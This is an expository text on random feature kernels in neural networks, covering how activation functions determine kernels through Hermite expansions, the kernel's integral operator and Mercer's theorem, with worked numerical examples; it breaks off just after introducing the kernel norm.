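# Random feature kernels, their integral operator, and what a neural network can learn from them

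## Random neurons and the mathematics needed to study them

A random feature kernel is a function of two inputs that a neural network defines before any training. Each neuron multiplies an input x, a list of d numbers, by a list of random weights v, adds up the products to get v·x, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ. The output σ(v·x) is a random feature. The kernel K(x,x′) is the average of σ(v·x)σ(v·x′) over all draws of v, and a large value means that the neurons respond similarly to x and x′. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) explains that the average over m neurons converges to K(x,x′) as m grows, so two very wide random networks with the same activation function have nearly the same kernel.

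Suppose a network receives n examples whose inputs come from a data distribution ν and whose labels come from an unknown target function f*. For a given activation function and ν, which parts of f* the network can learn and how large n must be depend largely on the kernel's integral operator T. This operator turns a function f into the function whose value at x is the average of K(x,x′)f(x′) over x′ drawn from ν.

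### Network layouts and training

A two-layer network with m neurons computes

f(x) = a_1σ(v_1·x) + … + a_mσ(v_m·x).

The v_i are the network's inner weights and the a_i are its output weights. Theorists usually start the inner weights at random. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) draws each v_i uniformly from the unit sphere, so every direction is equally likely.

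A three-layer network has a middle layer between the random neurons and the output. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, study the form

f(x) = (1/M) Σ_j a_j σ₁(w_j·h(x) + b_j), with h(x) = (σ(v_1·x), …, σ(v_m·x)).

Here h(x) lists the outputs of m random neurons, M is the number of middle neurons, and σ₁ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle weights w_j and the offsets b_j start at zero, and each a_j starts at +1 or −1 at random, so the untrained network outputs zero everywhere. The extra layer matters because the quantity inside a middle neuron's activation function, w_j·h(x), can be a quadratic or more complicated function of x, while the corresponding quantity in a two-layer network, v·x, is linear in x.

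The usual measure of error in this literature is the squared loss. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, define the test error as the average of (y − f(x))² over fresh inputs x with labels y. Nobody can compute that average from a finite sample, so training lowers the training error, which is the same average over the n training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the training error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it.

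If the inner weights stay fixed and only the a_i are trained, f is a weighted sum of m fixed functions. This is the random feature model. Its training error is a convex quadratic function of the a_i, so every local minimum is a global minimum. When many settings of the a_i fit the examples perfectly, gradient descent with small steps converges to the one closest to its starting point. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) treats the model either as a way to approximate a kernel method with less computation or as a simplified two-layer network.

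Training the inner weights changes the features and makes the training error non-convex, but it does not necessarily produce useful new features. In a sufficiently wide network with a certain scaling of the initial weights, each weight moves so little that a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point describes the trained network well. For each neuron, the expansion adds d functions of the form x_jσ′(v_i·x), where x_j is a coordinate of the input and σ′ is the derivative of σ. This gives the model md more adjustable parameters, but it is still a weighted sum of functions fixed by the random draw. Theorists call this the neural tangent regime, or lazy training. A network has to leave this regime to learn features, and the three-layer analysis by Nichani and colleagues covers training outside it.

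### Functions as vectors

To talk about "parts" of a target one needs a way to take functions apart, and linear algebra supplies one. Imagine first that ν puts equal probability on N possible inputs. A function is then just a list of N values, and the average of f(x)g(x) over the data is the ordinary dot product of two lists, divided by N. The same average works when inputs vary continuously:

⟨f,g⟩ = E_{x∼ν}[f(x)g(x)], ‖f‖² = ⟨f,f⟩.

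Two functions are orthogonal when ⟨f,g⟩ = 0. If at least one of them averages to zero, this is the same as being uncorrelated over the data. Orthogonality depends on the data distribution as well as the functions. For example, z and z² are orthogonal when z is a standard Gaussian variable, because the average of z³ is zero, but not when z is uniform between 0 and 1, because that average is then 1/4. When the labels carry no noise, the test error is the squared distance ‖f − f*‖², so learning f* means making this distance small.

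Operators on functions behave much like symmetric matrices, so a small matrix can illustrate most of the ideas needed here. The matrix A with rows (2,1) and (1,2) sends (1,0) to (2,1), which points in a new direction, but it sends (1,1) to (3,3) and leaves (1,−1) unchanged. Vectors that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues, here 3 and 1. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, which makes its effect on any other vector easy to compute. For example, (1,0) is the sum of (½,½) and (½,−½). A multiplies the first piece by 3 and the second by 1, and the results add up to (2,1). The operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. For a symmetric matrix, it equals the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, which is 3 for A.

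A multiplies the (1,1) piece by 3, its inverse divides that piece by 3, and both leave the other piece unchanged. If the second eigenvalue were 0.001, the inverse would multiply the second piece, and any error in it, by 1,000. The inverse of T likewise magnifies components with small eigenvalues, though T has eigenfunctions instead of eigenvectors. The standard error bound for kernel regression involves the inverse of T, so components of f* with small eigenvalues take many examples to learn. The bound that Nichani and colleagues prove for learning a feature involves T itself, so it doesn't divide by small eigenvalues.

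### Splitting a function by degree

The most convenient set of orthogonal axes depends on the data. For one standard Gaussian variable z the Hermite polynomials do the job. Start from the powers 1, z, z², z³ and so on, subtract from each one its overlap with the lower ones, and rescale the result to length one. After the constant function 1, this gives

h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

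Many papers, Ghorbani and colleagues among them, use the unscaled versions He_k, whose squared length is k!, so that h_k = He_k/√k!.

A function that looks purely cubic can be mostly linear when measured by squared length. The cube z³ equals 3h_1(z) + √6 h_3(z), and its squared length of 15 is the sum of 9 from the linear term and 6 from the cubic term. A learner that picks up only linear functions would therefore remove 60% of the squared error on this target.

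With d independent Gaussian coordinates, the orthonormal basis functions are products of normalized Hermite polynomials in the separate coordinates. The degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees, so x_1x_2 and (x_1² − 1)/√2 both have degree 2. The degree-k component of f is the sum of its projections onto all the products of degree k. Components of different degree are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to ‖f‖². The number of basis functions of degree k is the binomial coefficient (d+k−1 choose k), which is about d^k/k! when d is large and k stays fixed. For d = 100, there are 100 linear functions, 5,050 quadratic ones and 171,700 cubic ones.

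Much of the theory instead draws the data uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. The two settings are similar in high dimension, where a Gaussian vector has length close to √d, and the symmetry of the sphere makes many calculations exact. The axes are now the spherical harmonics. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial, restricted to the sphere, whose terms all have degree k and whose second derivatives in the d coordinates sum to zero. The product x_1x_2 is an example of degree 2. The square x_1² does not meet the derivative condition, but subtracting (x_1² + … + x_d²)/d from it gives a polynomial that does. On the sphere, this polynomial equals x_1² − 1, which is the second Hermite polynomial up to scale.

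On the sphere, x_1² + … + x_d² is constant, so there is one fewer quadratic function than for Gaussian data, leaving 5,049 at d = 100. The exact count for degree k ≥ 1 is ((2k+d−2)/k)·(k+d−3 choose k−1), again about d^k/k! for large d. Spherical harmonics that depend on x only through its component along one direction are the Gegenbauer polynomials. Suitably scaled, they converge to the Hermite polynomials as d grows, because a single coordinate of a random point on this sphere is nearly Gaussian. Calculations for Gaussian data are therefore often a good guide to data on the sphere, and vice versa.

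### Kernel regression and sample complexity

Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ_i c_iK(x_i,x), where x_i now stands for the i-th training input. It chooses the function that minimises Σ_i(y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖_K². The second term penalises the size of f, measured by the kernel norm ‖f‖_K, which penalises components with small eigenvalues more heavily, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has the closed-form weights c = (H + λI)^{-1}y, where y lists the n labels, I is the identity matrix and H is the n×n matrix with entries K(x_i,x_j). For a random feature kernel, if a two-layer network has frozen random neurons and only its output weights are fitted by least squares, with a suitably scaled penalty on their size, its predictions approach those of kernel regression as the width m goes to infinity. Theorems about kernel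 regression therefore also apply to very wide networks of this kind.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a method needs to bring the test error below a chosen level. In high dimension the power of d dominates, so results usually take the form "n of order d²". Without prior information about which degree-k functions occur in the target, a learner has about d^k/k! coefficients to estimate, which gives a rough idea of how many examples it needs. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, for uniform data on the sphere and a rotation-invariant kernel, kernel regression cannot fit the degree-k component with many fewer than d^k examples. Slightly more than d^k are enough if the kernel's eigenvalues are suitable. For targets that are polynomials of degree k, *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (2025) also gives the dependence on accuracy, with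 on the order of d^k/ε examples for a test error of ε. At d = 100, degree 4 already requires about a hundred million examples, the top of the range that Ghorbani and colleagues regard as typical of modern machine learning. Structure in the target can reduce this number. A function g(p(x)), where g takes a single number as input, can have high degree even though the hidden feature p is only quadratic, and a learner that finds p first may need few examples beyond those required to learn p.

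### How the subject developed

Fixed random weights are nearly as old as neural networks, and Harris traces them to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958. The kernel came from work in Bayesian statistics in the 1990s. Radford Neal showed that a one-hidden-layer network with random weights tends, as the number of neurons goes to infinity, to a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Neal's proof did not give the covariance of that process, which is the random feature kernel up to constants. Williams calculated it for sigmoidal and Gaussian neurons in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996). Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) starts from a kernel and constructs random features whose average product reproduces it, to avoid computing with the kernel's n×n matrix. On a forest-cover dataset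 of 522,000 examples, one version of their method took 25 minutes to reach the 2.2% error that an exact kernel machine reached in 44 hours. Cho and Saul's *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009) derives kernels for step functions, ReLU and higher powers of ReLU, and composes them to imitate networks with several layers. None of these kernels depends on the labels. In 2023, Nichani and colleagues used the integral operator to identify what a three-layer network learns from the labels. They showed that after one gradient step on the middle layer, the network holds a feature close to Tf*, up to scale. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) applies a related idea to many layers, looking at each one for features that are simple under the previous layer's kernel and correlate with the labels.

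## How an activation function determines a kernel

The random feature kernel, K(x,x′) = E_v[σ(v·x)σ(v·x′)], depends on the activation function σ and on the distribution of the weight vector v. If the d coordinates of v are independent standard Gaussians, written v ~ N(0,I), the expectation over v reduces to an expectation over two numbers, v·x and v·x′. Both are weighted sums of the coordinates of v, so they are jointly Gaussian. Their means are zero, their variances are |x|² and |x′|², and their covariance is x·x′ = |x||x′|ρ, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. These values determine the joint distribution, so for a given σ, K depends only on the two lengths and ρ, and rotating both inputs together does not change it.

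When both inputs have length one, K depends on them only through ρ. Then v·x and v·x′ are standard Gaussians X and Y with correlation ρ, and K = E[σ(X)σ(Y)]. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call this function of ρ the dual activation of σ. If the data lie on the sphere of radius √d and the weights have variance 1/d instead of 1, the same formulas hold with ρ = x·x′/d.

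### The Hermite rule

Expand the activation function in the normalized Hermite polynomials, σ = a_0h_0 + a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + …, where h_0 = 1 and a_k is the average of σ(z)h_k(z) over a standard Gaussian z. This works whenever σ(z)² has a finite average, which is true of every activation function in common use. For unit-length inputs the kernel is then

K = a_0² + a_1²ρ + a_2²ρ² + a_3²ρ³ + …

To see why, substitute the expansion into E[σ(X)σ(Y)]. This leaves a double sum of terms a_ja_kE[h_j(X)h_k(Y)], so the task is to find those averages. The Hermite polynomials have the generating function

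e^{tz − t²/2} = Σ_k t^k h_k(z)/√k!.

We multiply the generating function e^{tX − t²/2} = Σ_k h_k(X) t^k/√(k!) by the same function of Y with parameter s, then average. The sum tX + sY is Gaussian with variance t² + s² + 2tsρ, so e^{tX+sY} averages to e^{(t²+s²)/2 + tsρ}, and the product averages to e^{tsρ}. The power series of e^{tsρ} contains only equal powers of t and s, so E[h_j(X)h_k(Y)] is zero when j ≠ k. Comparing the coefficients of t^k s^k shows that it is ρ^k when j = k. *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks* (Liang and Tran-Bach, 2020) derives the same rule by expanding the joint density of X and Y in Hermite polynomials.

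The factor ρ^k makes the high-degree parts of σ matter mainly for inputs that are close together. Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, and for such a pair the cubic part of σ contributes only about a_3²/1000 to the kernel.

K is a valid kernel, meaning that the matrix with entries K(x_i,x_j) is positive semidefinite for every finite set of inputs, so Σ_ij c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j) ≥ 0 for all real numbers c_i. Without this property, the squared kernel norm in kernel regression could be negative. Each power ρ^k = (x·x′)^k is valid because it is the dot product of two vectors, one listing all products of k coordinates of x and the other doing the same for x′. A sum of valid kernels with nonnegative weights is also valid, and K is such a sum because its weights a_k² are squares.

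A function with negative weights can fail to be a valid kernel. For example, (3ρ² − 1)/2 is valid for unit vectors in three dimensions but not in four. Four mutually perpendicular unit vectors give a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Its sixteen entries add up to −2, so setting every c_i to 1 gives a negative result.

### Kernels with closed forms

Several common activation functions have kernels with short formulas, listed here for unit-length inputs and v ~ N(0,I). In the last row, each neuron also has a random phase b, uniform between 0 and 2π.

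| Activation function | Kernel | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | ρ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z² | 1 + 2ρ² | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| step (1 if z > 0, else 0) | (π − arccos ρ)/2π | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | (√(1−ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/2π | 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.159 |
| erf(z) | (2/π) arcsin(2ρ/3) | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0 |
| √2 cos(z + b) | e^{ρ−1} | 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 |

The linear and quadratic kernels follow from the Hermite rule, since z = h_1 and z² = 1 + √2h_2. For the step function, the kernel is the probability that v·x and v·x′ are both positive. This probability depends only on the direction of v's projection onto the plane of x and x′, and all directions are equally likely. The directions with v·x > 0 fill half a circle, and so do those with v·x′ > 0. If the inputs are an angle θ apart, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ, so the kernel is (π − θ)/(2π).

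Daniely and colleagues prove that the kernel of σ′ is the derivative of the kernel of σ with respect to ρ, because the derivative of h_k is √k h_{k−1}. The derivative of ReLU is the step function, so integrating the step kernel gives the ReLU kernel up to a constant. The ReLU kernel's value at ρ = 0, which is a_0² = 1/(2π), fixes that constant. Both kernels belong to Cho and Saul's family of arc-cosine kernels.

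The kernel for erf, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, is Williams's sigmoidal kernel in the special case without offsets. The value erf(z) is the average of the sign of √2z + g over a standard Gaussian g, so an erf neuron behaves on average like a sign neuron with noise in its input. With independent noise, the inputs X and Y become √2X + g and √2Y + g′. Each has variance 3 and their covariance is 2ρ, so their correlation is 2ρ/3. The kernel for sign neurons is (2/π) times the arcsine of the correlation, so the erf kernel is (2/π) arcsin(2ρ/3).

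The cosine feature comes from Rahimi and Recht. Multiplying √2 cos(v·x + b) by √2 cos(v·x′ + b) gives cos(v·(x − x′)) plus a term containing 2b, which averages to zero over the random phase. Averaging cos(v·(x − x′)) over Gaussian v gives e^{−|x−x′|²/2} for inputs of any length. This is the Gaussian kernel, one of the most widely used in machine learning. On the unit sphere |x − x′|² = 2 − 2ρ, so the kernel is e^{ρ−1}. Without the phase, √2 cos(z) has the kernel 2cosh(ρ)/e, which contains only even powers of ρ, and √2 sin(z) has the kernel 2sinh(ρ)/e, which contains only odd powers. The random phase averages these two kernels, so e^{ρ−1} contains both even and odd powers.

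Different activation functions can share a kernel. Daniely and colleagues show that a suitably scaled exponential also gives e^{ρ−1} on the unit sphere. The correct scaling is e^{z−1}. Their table lists e^{z−2}, which is an error because its square does not average to one.

### ReLU in numbers

For ReLU the first coefficients are easy to compute by hand. The average of max(0,z) is 1/√(2π), so a_0² = 1/2π ≈ 0.1592. The average of z·max(0,z) is half the average of z², so a_1 = ½ and a_1² = 0.25. Continuing in this way gives a_2² = 1/4π ≈ 0.0796, a_3² = 0 and a_4² = 1/48π ≈ 0.0066. At ρ = 0.5 the series through degree 4 is

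0.1592 + 0.1250 + 0.0199 + 0 + 0.0004 = 0.3045,

which agrees with the closed form to four decimals. The next nonzero term, of degree 6, adds only 0.00003.

At ρ = 1 the powers of ρ don't shrink the later terms, so the series converges more slowly. Daniely and colleagues find that the terms through degree 2 give 97.7% of the total and those through degree 4 give 99.1%. At ρ = −1 the terms cancel and the kernel is zero, because no ReLU neuron without an offset is active on both x and −x.

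The coefficient a_3 is zero for ReLU because the odd part of ReLU is linear. Every activation function is the sum of an even part, (σ(z) + σ(−z))/2, which contains only Hermite polynomials of even degree, and an odd part, (σ(z) − σ(−z))/2, which contains only those of odd degree. For ReLU the parts are |z|/2 and z/2, so every odd coefficient above a_1 is zero. The same coefficients are zero for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. Both have the form z·g(z) with g(z) + g(−z) = 1, and the odd part of any such function is z/2. Replacing ReLU with GELU therefore does not add a cubic term to the kernel. The functions erf and tanh are odd, so their kernels lack all the even powers, including the constant.

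### Smoothness and the high-degree terms

How quickly a_k² shrinks as k grows depends largely on how smooth the activation function is. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) analyses functions that are infinitely smooth everywhere except possibly at zero, which include nearly all common choices. Let s be the order of the first derivative that jumps at zero, counting the function itself as order 0. The step function has s = 0, ReLU and SELU have s = 1, and ELU with its usual parameter has s = 2. For GELU and tanh no derivative jumps, so s is infinite.

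The jump affects the kernel near ρ = 1, where Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that, apart from a polynomial and a remainder, the kernel behaves like (1−ρ)^{s+1/2}. For example, the step kernel drops from its maximum by about 0.225√(1−ρ), while the ReLU kernel first drops linearly, by (1−ρ)/2, followed by a term in (1−ρ)^{3/2}. The non-integer power determines how fast the nonzero coefficients of the series shrink. They fall off roughly as k^{−3/2} for the step function and k^{−5/2} for ReLU, and faster than any power of k for GELU.

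The result also describes which functions have a finite kernel norm when the neurons have random offsets. For inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and finite s, they are the functions with about d/2 + s square-integrable derivatives, a class known as a Sobolev space. ReLU and SELU therefore share a class, although their kernels are different functions of ρ. Squared ReLU and ELU also share a class with each other, so the fast growth of squared ReLU for large inputs does not affect the class. Adding random layers does not change the class as long as s is at least 1 and finite. Depth does matter for polynomial activation functions, because composing polynomials raises the degree.

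This statement concerns only classes of functions, so two kernels with the same class can still give noticeably different predictions from a finite sample. In high dimension, the first few coefficients often matter more than the tail.

### Offsets, input length and uneven directions

With an offset b, usually called a bias, a neuron's output becomes σ(v·x + b), and the kernel is an average over b as well as v. A random Gaussian offset acts like the weight on one extra input coordinate whose value never changes. Daniely and colleagues give the offset variance β and the weights variance 1 − β. For unit-length inputs, the two quantities entering the activation function then have correlation (1−β)ρ + β, so

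K = Σ_k a_k²((1−β)ρ + β)^k.

Each power now expands into lower powers of ρ, which restores the powers that symmetry had removed. For ReLU with β = ½, the coefficient of ρ³ rises from zero to about 0.0026. Even this small cubic term lets the kernel represent cubic functions, which it could not do without one. The same offset raises the kernel's value for perpendicular inputs from 0.159 to 0.304, since all inputs now share a constant coordinate. Offsets that all start at zero leave the random feature kernel unchanged.

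Input length matters because v·x has standard deviation r = |x|. The relevant coefficients are those of the rescaled function σ(rz). Calling them a_k(r), the general kernel for inputs of lengths r and r′ is Σ_k a_k(r)a_k(r′)ρ^k. For ReLU, multiplying the input by r multiplies the output by r, so the kernel is just rr′ times its unit-length value. The step kernel does not depend on length at all. With erf the length changes the shape of the kernel:

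K = (2/π) arcsin(2rr′ρ / √((1 + 2r²)(1 + 2r′²))).

Short inputs stay in the nearly linear middle of erf, so they give a kernel close to (4/π)rr′ρ, the kernel of a linear network. Inputs of length 10 give nearly the same kernel as sign neurons. Rescaling the data can therefore have the same effect as changing the activation function. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) extends the Hermite series to inputs of any nonzero length and uses it to approximate kernels that have no closed form. In its experiments, the truncated series is much more accurate for smooth functions, such as Gaussians and sinusoids, than for ReLU. This is expected, because the ReLU coefficients decay more slowly.

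If the weights have a covariance matrix Σ other than the identity, the same formulas apply after replacing each input x by Σ^{1/2}x. This stretches the data along the directions in which the weights vary most. For example, x = (1,1)/√2 and x′ = (1,−1)/√2 are perpendicular. If the first weight has variance 1.8 and the second 0.2, independently, the transformed inputs still have length one, but the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The ReLU kernel rises from 0.159 to 0.414 because the inputs agree in their first coordinate, where the weights now vary most.

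Sparse connections change the kernel more drastically. Harris considers neurons that each receive q randomly chosen coordinates out of d. The kernel is then the ordinary kernel on q coordinates, averaged over all sets of q coordinates. With q = 1 and step neurons, it is proportional to the fraction of coordinates in which x and x′ have the same sign. Such a network can compute only sums of functions of single coordinates, so it cannot represent the product x_1x_2, no matter how many neurons it has. With q = 2, pairwise products become possible. Sparse connections also make the kernel less sensitive to errors in a few coordinates, since an error in one coordinate reaches only a fraction q/d of the neurons.

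Tian (2025), in *Ridge Kernel Averaging and Uniform Approximation*, shows that a fixed type of neuron cannot produce every kernel, whatever the distribution of directions and offsets. The reachable kernels are averages of products ψ(x)ψ(x′), where ψ is the response of a single neuron, together with limits of such averages. Each response varies along only one direction. For example, an average of products exactly equals the kernel g(x)g(x′) with g(x) = x_1x_2 only if practically every neuron computes a multiple of x_1x_2, which no single neuron does. Tian also finds that if the response is a polynomial of degree at most m, weighted sums of neurons are polynomials of degree at most m, whatever the distribution. If the response is continuous and not a polynomial, weighted sums of neurons with all possible directions and offsets can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set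 of inputs.

### From a kernel back to an activation function

The Hermite rule also works in reverse. Suppose the wanted kernel on the unit sphere is b_0 + b_1ρ + b_2ρ² + …, with nonnegative coefficients and a finite sum. Then

σ(z) = √b_0 h_0(z) + √b_1 h_1(z) + √b_2 h_2(z) + …

has exactly this kernel when v ~ N(0,I). To get (ρ + ρ²)/2, for example, use z/√2 + (z² − 1)/2. A theorem that Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1942 implies that nothing is missing from this construction if the kernel has to work in every dimension: a continuous function of ρ is a valid kernel on all unit spheres only if its power series has nonnegative coefficients.

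For a fixed dimension d, more kernels are valid, such as (3ρ² − 1)/2 in three dimensions, and Liang and Tran-Bach give a construction that covers them too. It draws v uniformly from the unit sphere and expands the kernel in P_k, the degree-k Gegenbauer polynomials for dimension d, scaled so that P_k(1) = 1. Schoenberg's condition for fixed d is that all the coefficients α_k are nonnegative. The activation function is then the sum of √(α_kN_k) P_k, where N_k is the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree k. In the three-dimensional example, N_2 = 5 and the activation function is √5(3z² − 1)/2. Rahimi and Recht instead keep the cosine and change the distribution of v to match a kernel that depends only on x − x′.

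A kernel determines the size of each a_k but not its sign, so many activation functions have the same kernel. For example, flipping the sign of a_0 for ReLU gives max(0,z) − 0.798, which is ReLU minus twice its average output. This function takes negative values but has the same kernel as ReLU on unit-length inputs, so an infinitely wide network with frozen neurons and the usual penalty would make the same predictions with either function. The kernels differ for inputs of length 2, because the ReLU part of the output doubles and the constant does not. The predictions may also differ if the inner weights are trained, since the updates depend directly on σ and its derivative.

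Liang and Tran-Bach use the reverse construction to replace several random layers with one. If the activation function is scaled so that K(x,x) = 1, the kernel of a network with L infinitely wide random layers is the one-layer function of ρ applied L times in succession. The power series of the result again has nonnegative coefficients, and their square roots define a single "compressed" activation function. Liang and Tran-Bach tested this with 2,048 random features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, cutting each series off at degree 20. With features from ReLU, test accuracy fell from 47% for one layer to 39% for four and 30% for eight. With the sigmoid, it stayed between 43% and 44%.

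Depth did not help much in this test, plausibly because of how the kernel changes when it is applied repeatedly. Daniely and colleagues prove that with any nonlinear activation function, the kernel approaches the same constant for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, so it eventually hardly distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones. After centring and scaling, the sigmoid is about 99% linear by squared size, so its kernel changes slowly from layer to layer.

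Designing a kernel for a particular task looks more promising. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) proves that one hidden layer with a suitable activation function can realize any positive-semidefinite kernel that depends only on the dot product of normalized inputs, either as a random feature kernel or as a neural tangent kernel. In one experiment, a finite one-hidden-layer network designed this way imitated the training and generalization of a deep ReLU network. In another, a designed network did far better than ReLU networks on a parity problem, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of inputs have a particular value. This problem favours the method because the designer knows in advance which kernel the target requires.

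When the right kernel is unknown, the data can help choose it. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (Ma, Yang and Yang, 2025) studies networks that keep v random but learn the activation function as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps at evenly spaced points. Since the bump weights determine the a_k, training them adjusts the kernel. All neurons still share one activation function, and the distribution of directions stays fixed, so if that distribution is uniform, training cannot make the kernel favour one direction over another.

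The high-degree part of a designed function often matters less than its formula suggests. For n random unit-length inputs in d dimensions, the cosine ρ between two different inputs is of order 1/√d, so its high powers nearly vanish off the diagonal of the kernel matrix, while ρ = 1 on the diagonal. Liang and Tran-Bach prove that if d grows faster than n^{2/(k+1)}, the terms above degree k together act like a multiple of the identity matrix. In kernel regression, this affects the fitted weights in the same way as increasing the penalty λ. For ReLU with k = 2, the increase is about 0.011.

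### The error from finitely many neurons

A real network has m neurons and estimates K(x,x′) by the average of m products σ(v_i·x)σ(v_i·x′). The estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of a single product divided by √m. For ReLU and x = x′ with length one, the product is max(0,z)², where z = v_i·x. Its average is 1/2 and the average of its square is 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. With 10,000 neurons the standard error is √1.25/100 ≈ 0.011, or about 2% of the true value 0.5. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 1.25 million neurons. For perpendicular inputs of length one, 10,000 neurons give a standard error of about 0.005 on a true value of 0.159.

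The activation function also affects this error. With z², the variance of the product at x = x′ is 96, so the estimate from 10,000 neurons has a standard error of about 0.1 on a true value of 3. The cosine features of the Gaussian kernel are bounded and give a standard error of 0.007 on a true value of 1.

Kernel regression uses all n² entries of the kernel matrix, so all of them must be accurate. Daniely and colleagues show that, for one random ReLU layer, a width of order log(1/δ)/ε² keeps the error at a given pair of inputs below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Because this width depends on δ only through its logarithm, covering all n² pairs multiplies the required width by only a factor of order log n. For deep ReLU networks, the width their bound requires grows with the square of the depth, while for smooth bounded activation functions it grows exponentially with depth. Harris bounds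 the error for all pairs of inputs at once, including those outside the training set. This requires on the order of (dκ²/ε²) log(C/ε) neurons, where κ is the steepest slope of the activation function and C is a constant.

The estimated kernel matrix can have small errors in its entries but large relative errors in its small eigenvalues. With m neurons and n examples, it is an n×n matrix of rank at most m. With 1,000 neurons and 5,000 examples, at least 4,000 of its eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, even if the exact kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalues.

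## How the data distribution turns the kernel into an operator

A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, regardless of how common those inputs are. The data distribution ν enters through the integral operator,

(Tf)(x) = E_{x′∼ν}[K(x,x′)f(x′)].

For a given x, (Tf)(x) is an average of f over the data, weighted toward inputs similar to x. If ν puts equal probability on N inputs, T is the N×N matrix of kernel values divided by N, applied to the list of f's values at those inputs. Changing ν changes T even if the neurons, and therefore K, stay the same.

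### Two steps through the neurons

Substituting K(x,x′) = E_v[σ(v·x)σ(v·x′)] and averaging over x′ first splits T into two steps:

c(v) = E_{x′∼ν}[σ(v·x′)f(x′)], then (Tf)(x) = E_v[c(v)σ(v·x)].

The first step computes c(v), the average product of f and the output of random neuron v. This is the neuron's correlation with f, without the usual centring and scaling. The second step adds up the neurons' outputs, weighted by c(v). Tf is therefore the output of an infinitely wide two-layer network in which neuron v has output weight c(v). *A Convergence Analysis of the Random Feature Method for Linear PDEs* (Chen, Luo and Peng, 2026) writes this as T = ΦΦ*, where Φ* is the first step and Φ the second.

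The main properties of T follow quickly from this form. If f and g have correlations c_f(v) and c_g(v) with the neurons, then

⟨g,Tf⟩ = E_v[c_g(v)c_f(v)].

Swapping f and g leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so T is symmetric. With g = f the right-hand side is E_v[c_f(v)²], which cannot be negative, so T has no negative eigenvalues. Also, Tf = 0 only if c_f(v) = 0 for almost every v. Such an f is orthogonal to almost every random neuron, so adding more neurons does not help represent it.

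### Mercer's theorem

As long as K(x,x) has a finite average over the data, T has orthonormal eigenfunctions φ_1, φ_2, … with eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … that shrink towards zero. If f has coefficients f_i = ⟨f,φ_i⟩, then Tf = Σ_i μ_i f_i φ_i.

James Mercer proved in 1909 that the same eigenfunctions rebuild the kernel:

K(x,x′) = Σ_i μ_i φ_i(x)φ_i(x′).

If K is continuous and the inputs fill a closed, bounded set, this series converges uniformly. Setting x′ = x and averaging over the data gives Σ_i μ_i = E[K(x,x)], so the eigenvalues have a fixed sum. For ReLU neurons with v ~ N(0,I) and unit-length inputs, this sum is ½. If many eigenfunctions are equally important, each must therefore have a small eigenvalue.

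A single neuron has a similar expansion. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, a study of random features in financial forecasting, treats the first of the two steps as an operator in its own right and decomposes it. In the notation used here, the result is

σ(v·x) = Σ_i √μ_i φ_i(x)ψ_i(v),

where the ψ_i are orthonormal functions of v. Each random neuron is thus a random mixture of the eigenfunctions, and the typical coefficient of φ_i in the mixture is √μ_i. An eigenfunction with μ_i = 10⁻⁸ typically has a coefficient of about 10⁻⁴.

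### From the operator to the kernel matrix

A finite sample lets us approximate T by replacing ν with the uniform distribution over the n training inputs, which turns T into H/n, where H is the kernel matrix from kernel regression. Multiplying row i of H/n by the values of f at the training inputs gives (1/n)Σ_j K(x_i,x_j)f(x_j), which converges to (Tf)(x_i) as n grows. Each eigenvalue of H/n converges to the corresponding eigenvalue of T, and the entries of an eigenvector approximate the values of an eigenfunction at the training inputs, up to scale. The eigenvalues of H are near nμ_i, so a penalty λ in kernel regression mainly affects eigenfunctions with μ_i below about λ/n.

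H/n approximates the large eigenvalues of T well but can approximate the small ones poorly. H/n has only n eigenvalues, while T usually has infinitely many. Even when T maps a function to zero, H/n may not map the function's values at the training points to zero. The circle below gives an example.

### The kernel norm

The kernel norm ‖f‖_K used as the penalty in kernel regression has a simple formula in terms of the eigenvalues:

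‖f‖_K² = Σ_i f_i²/μ_i.

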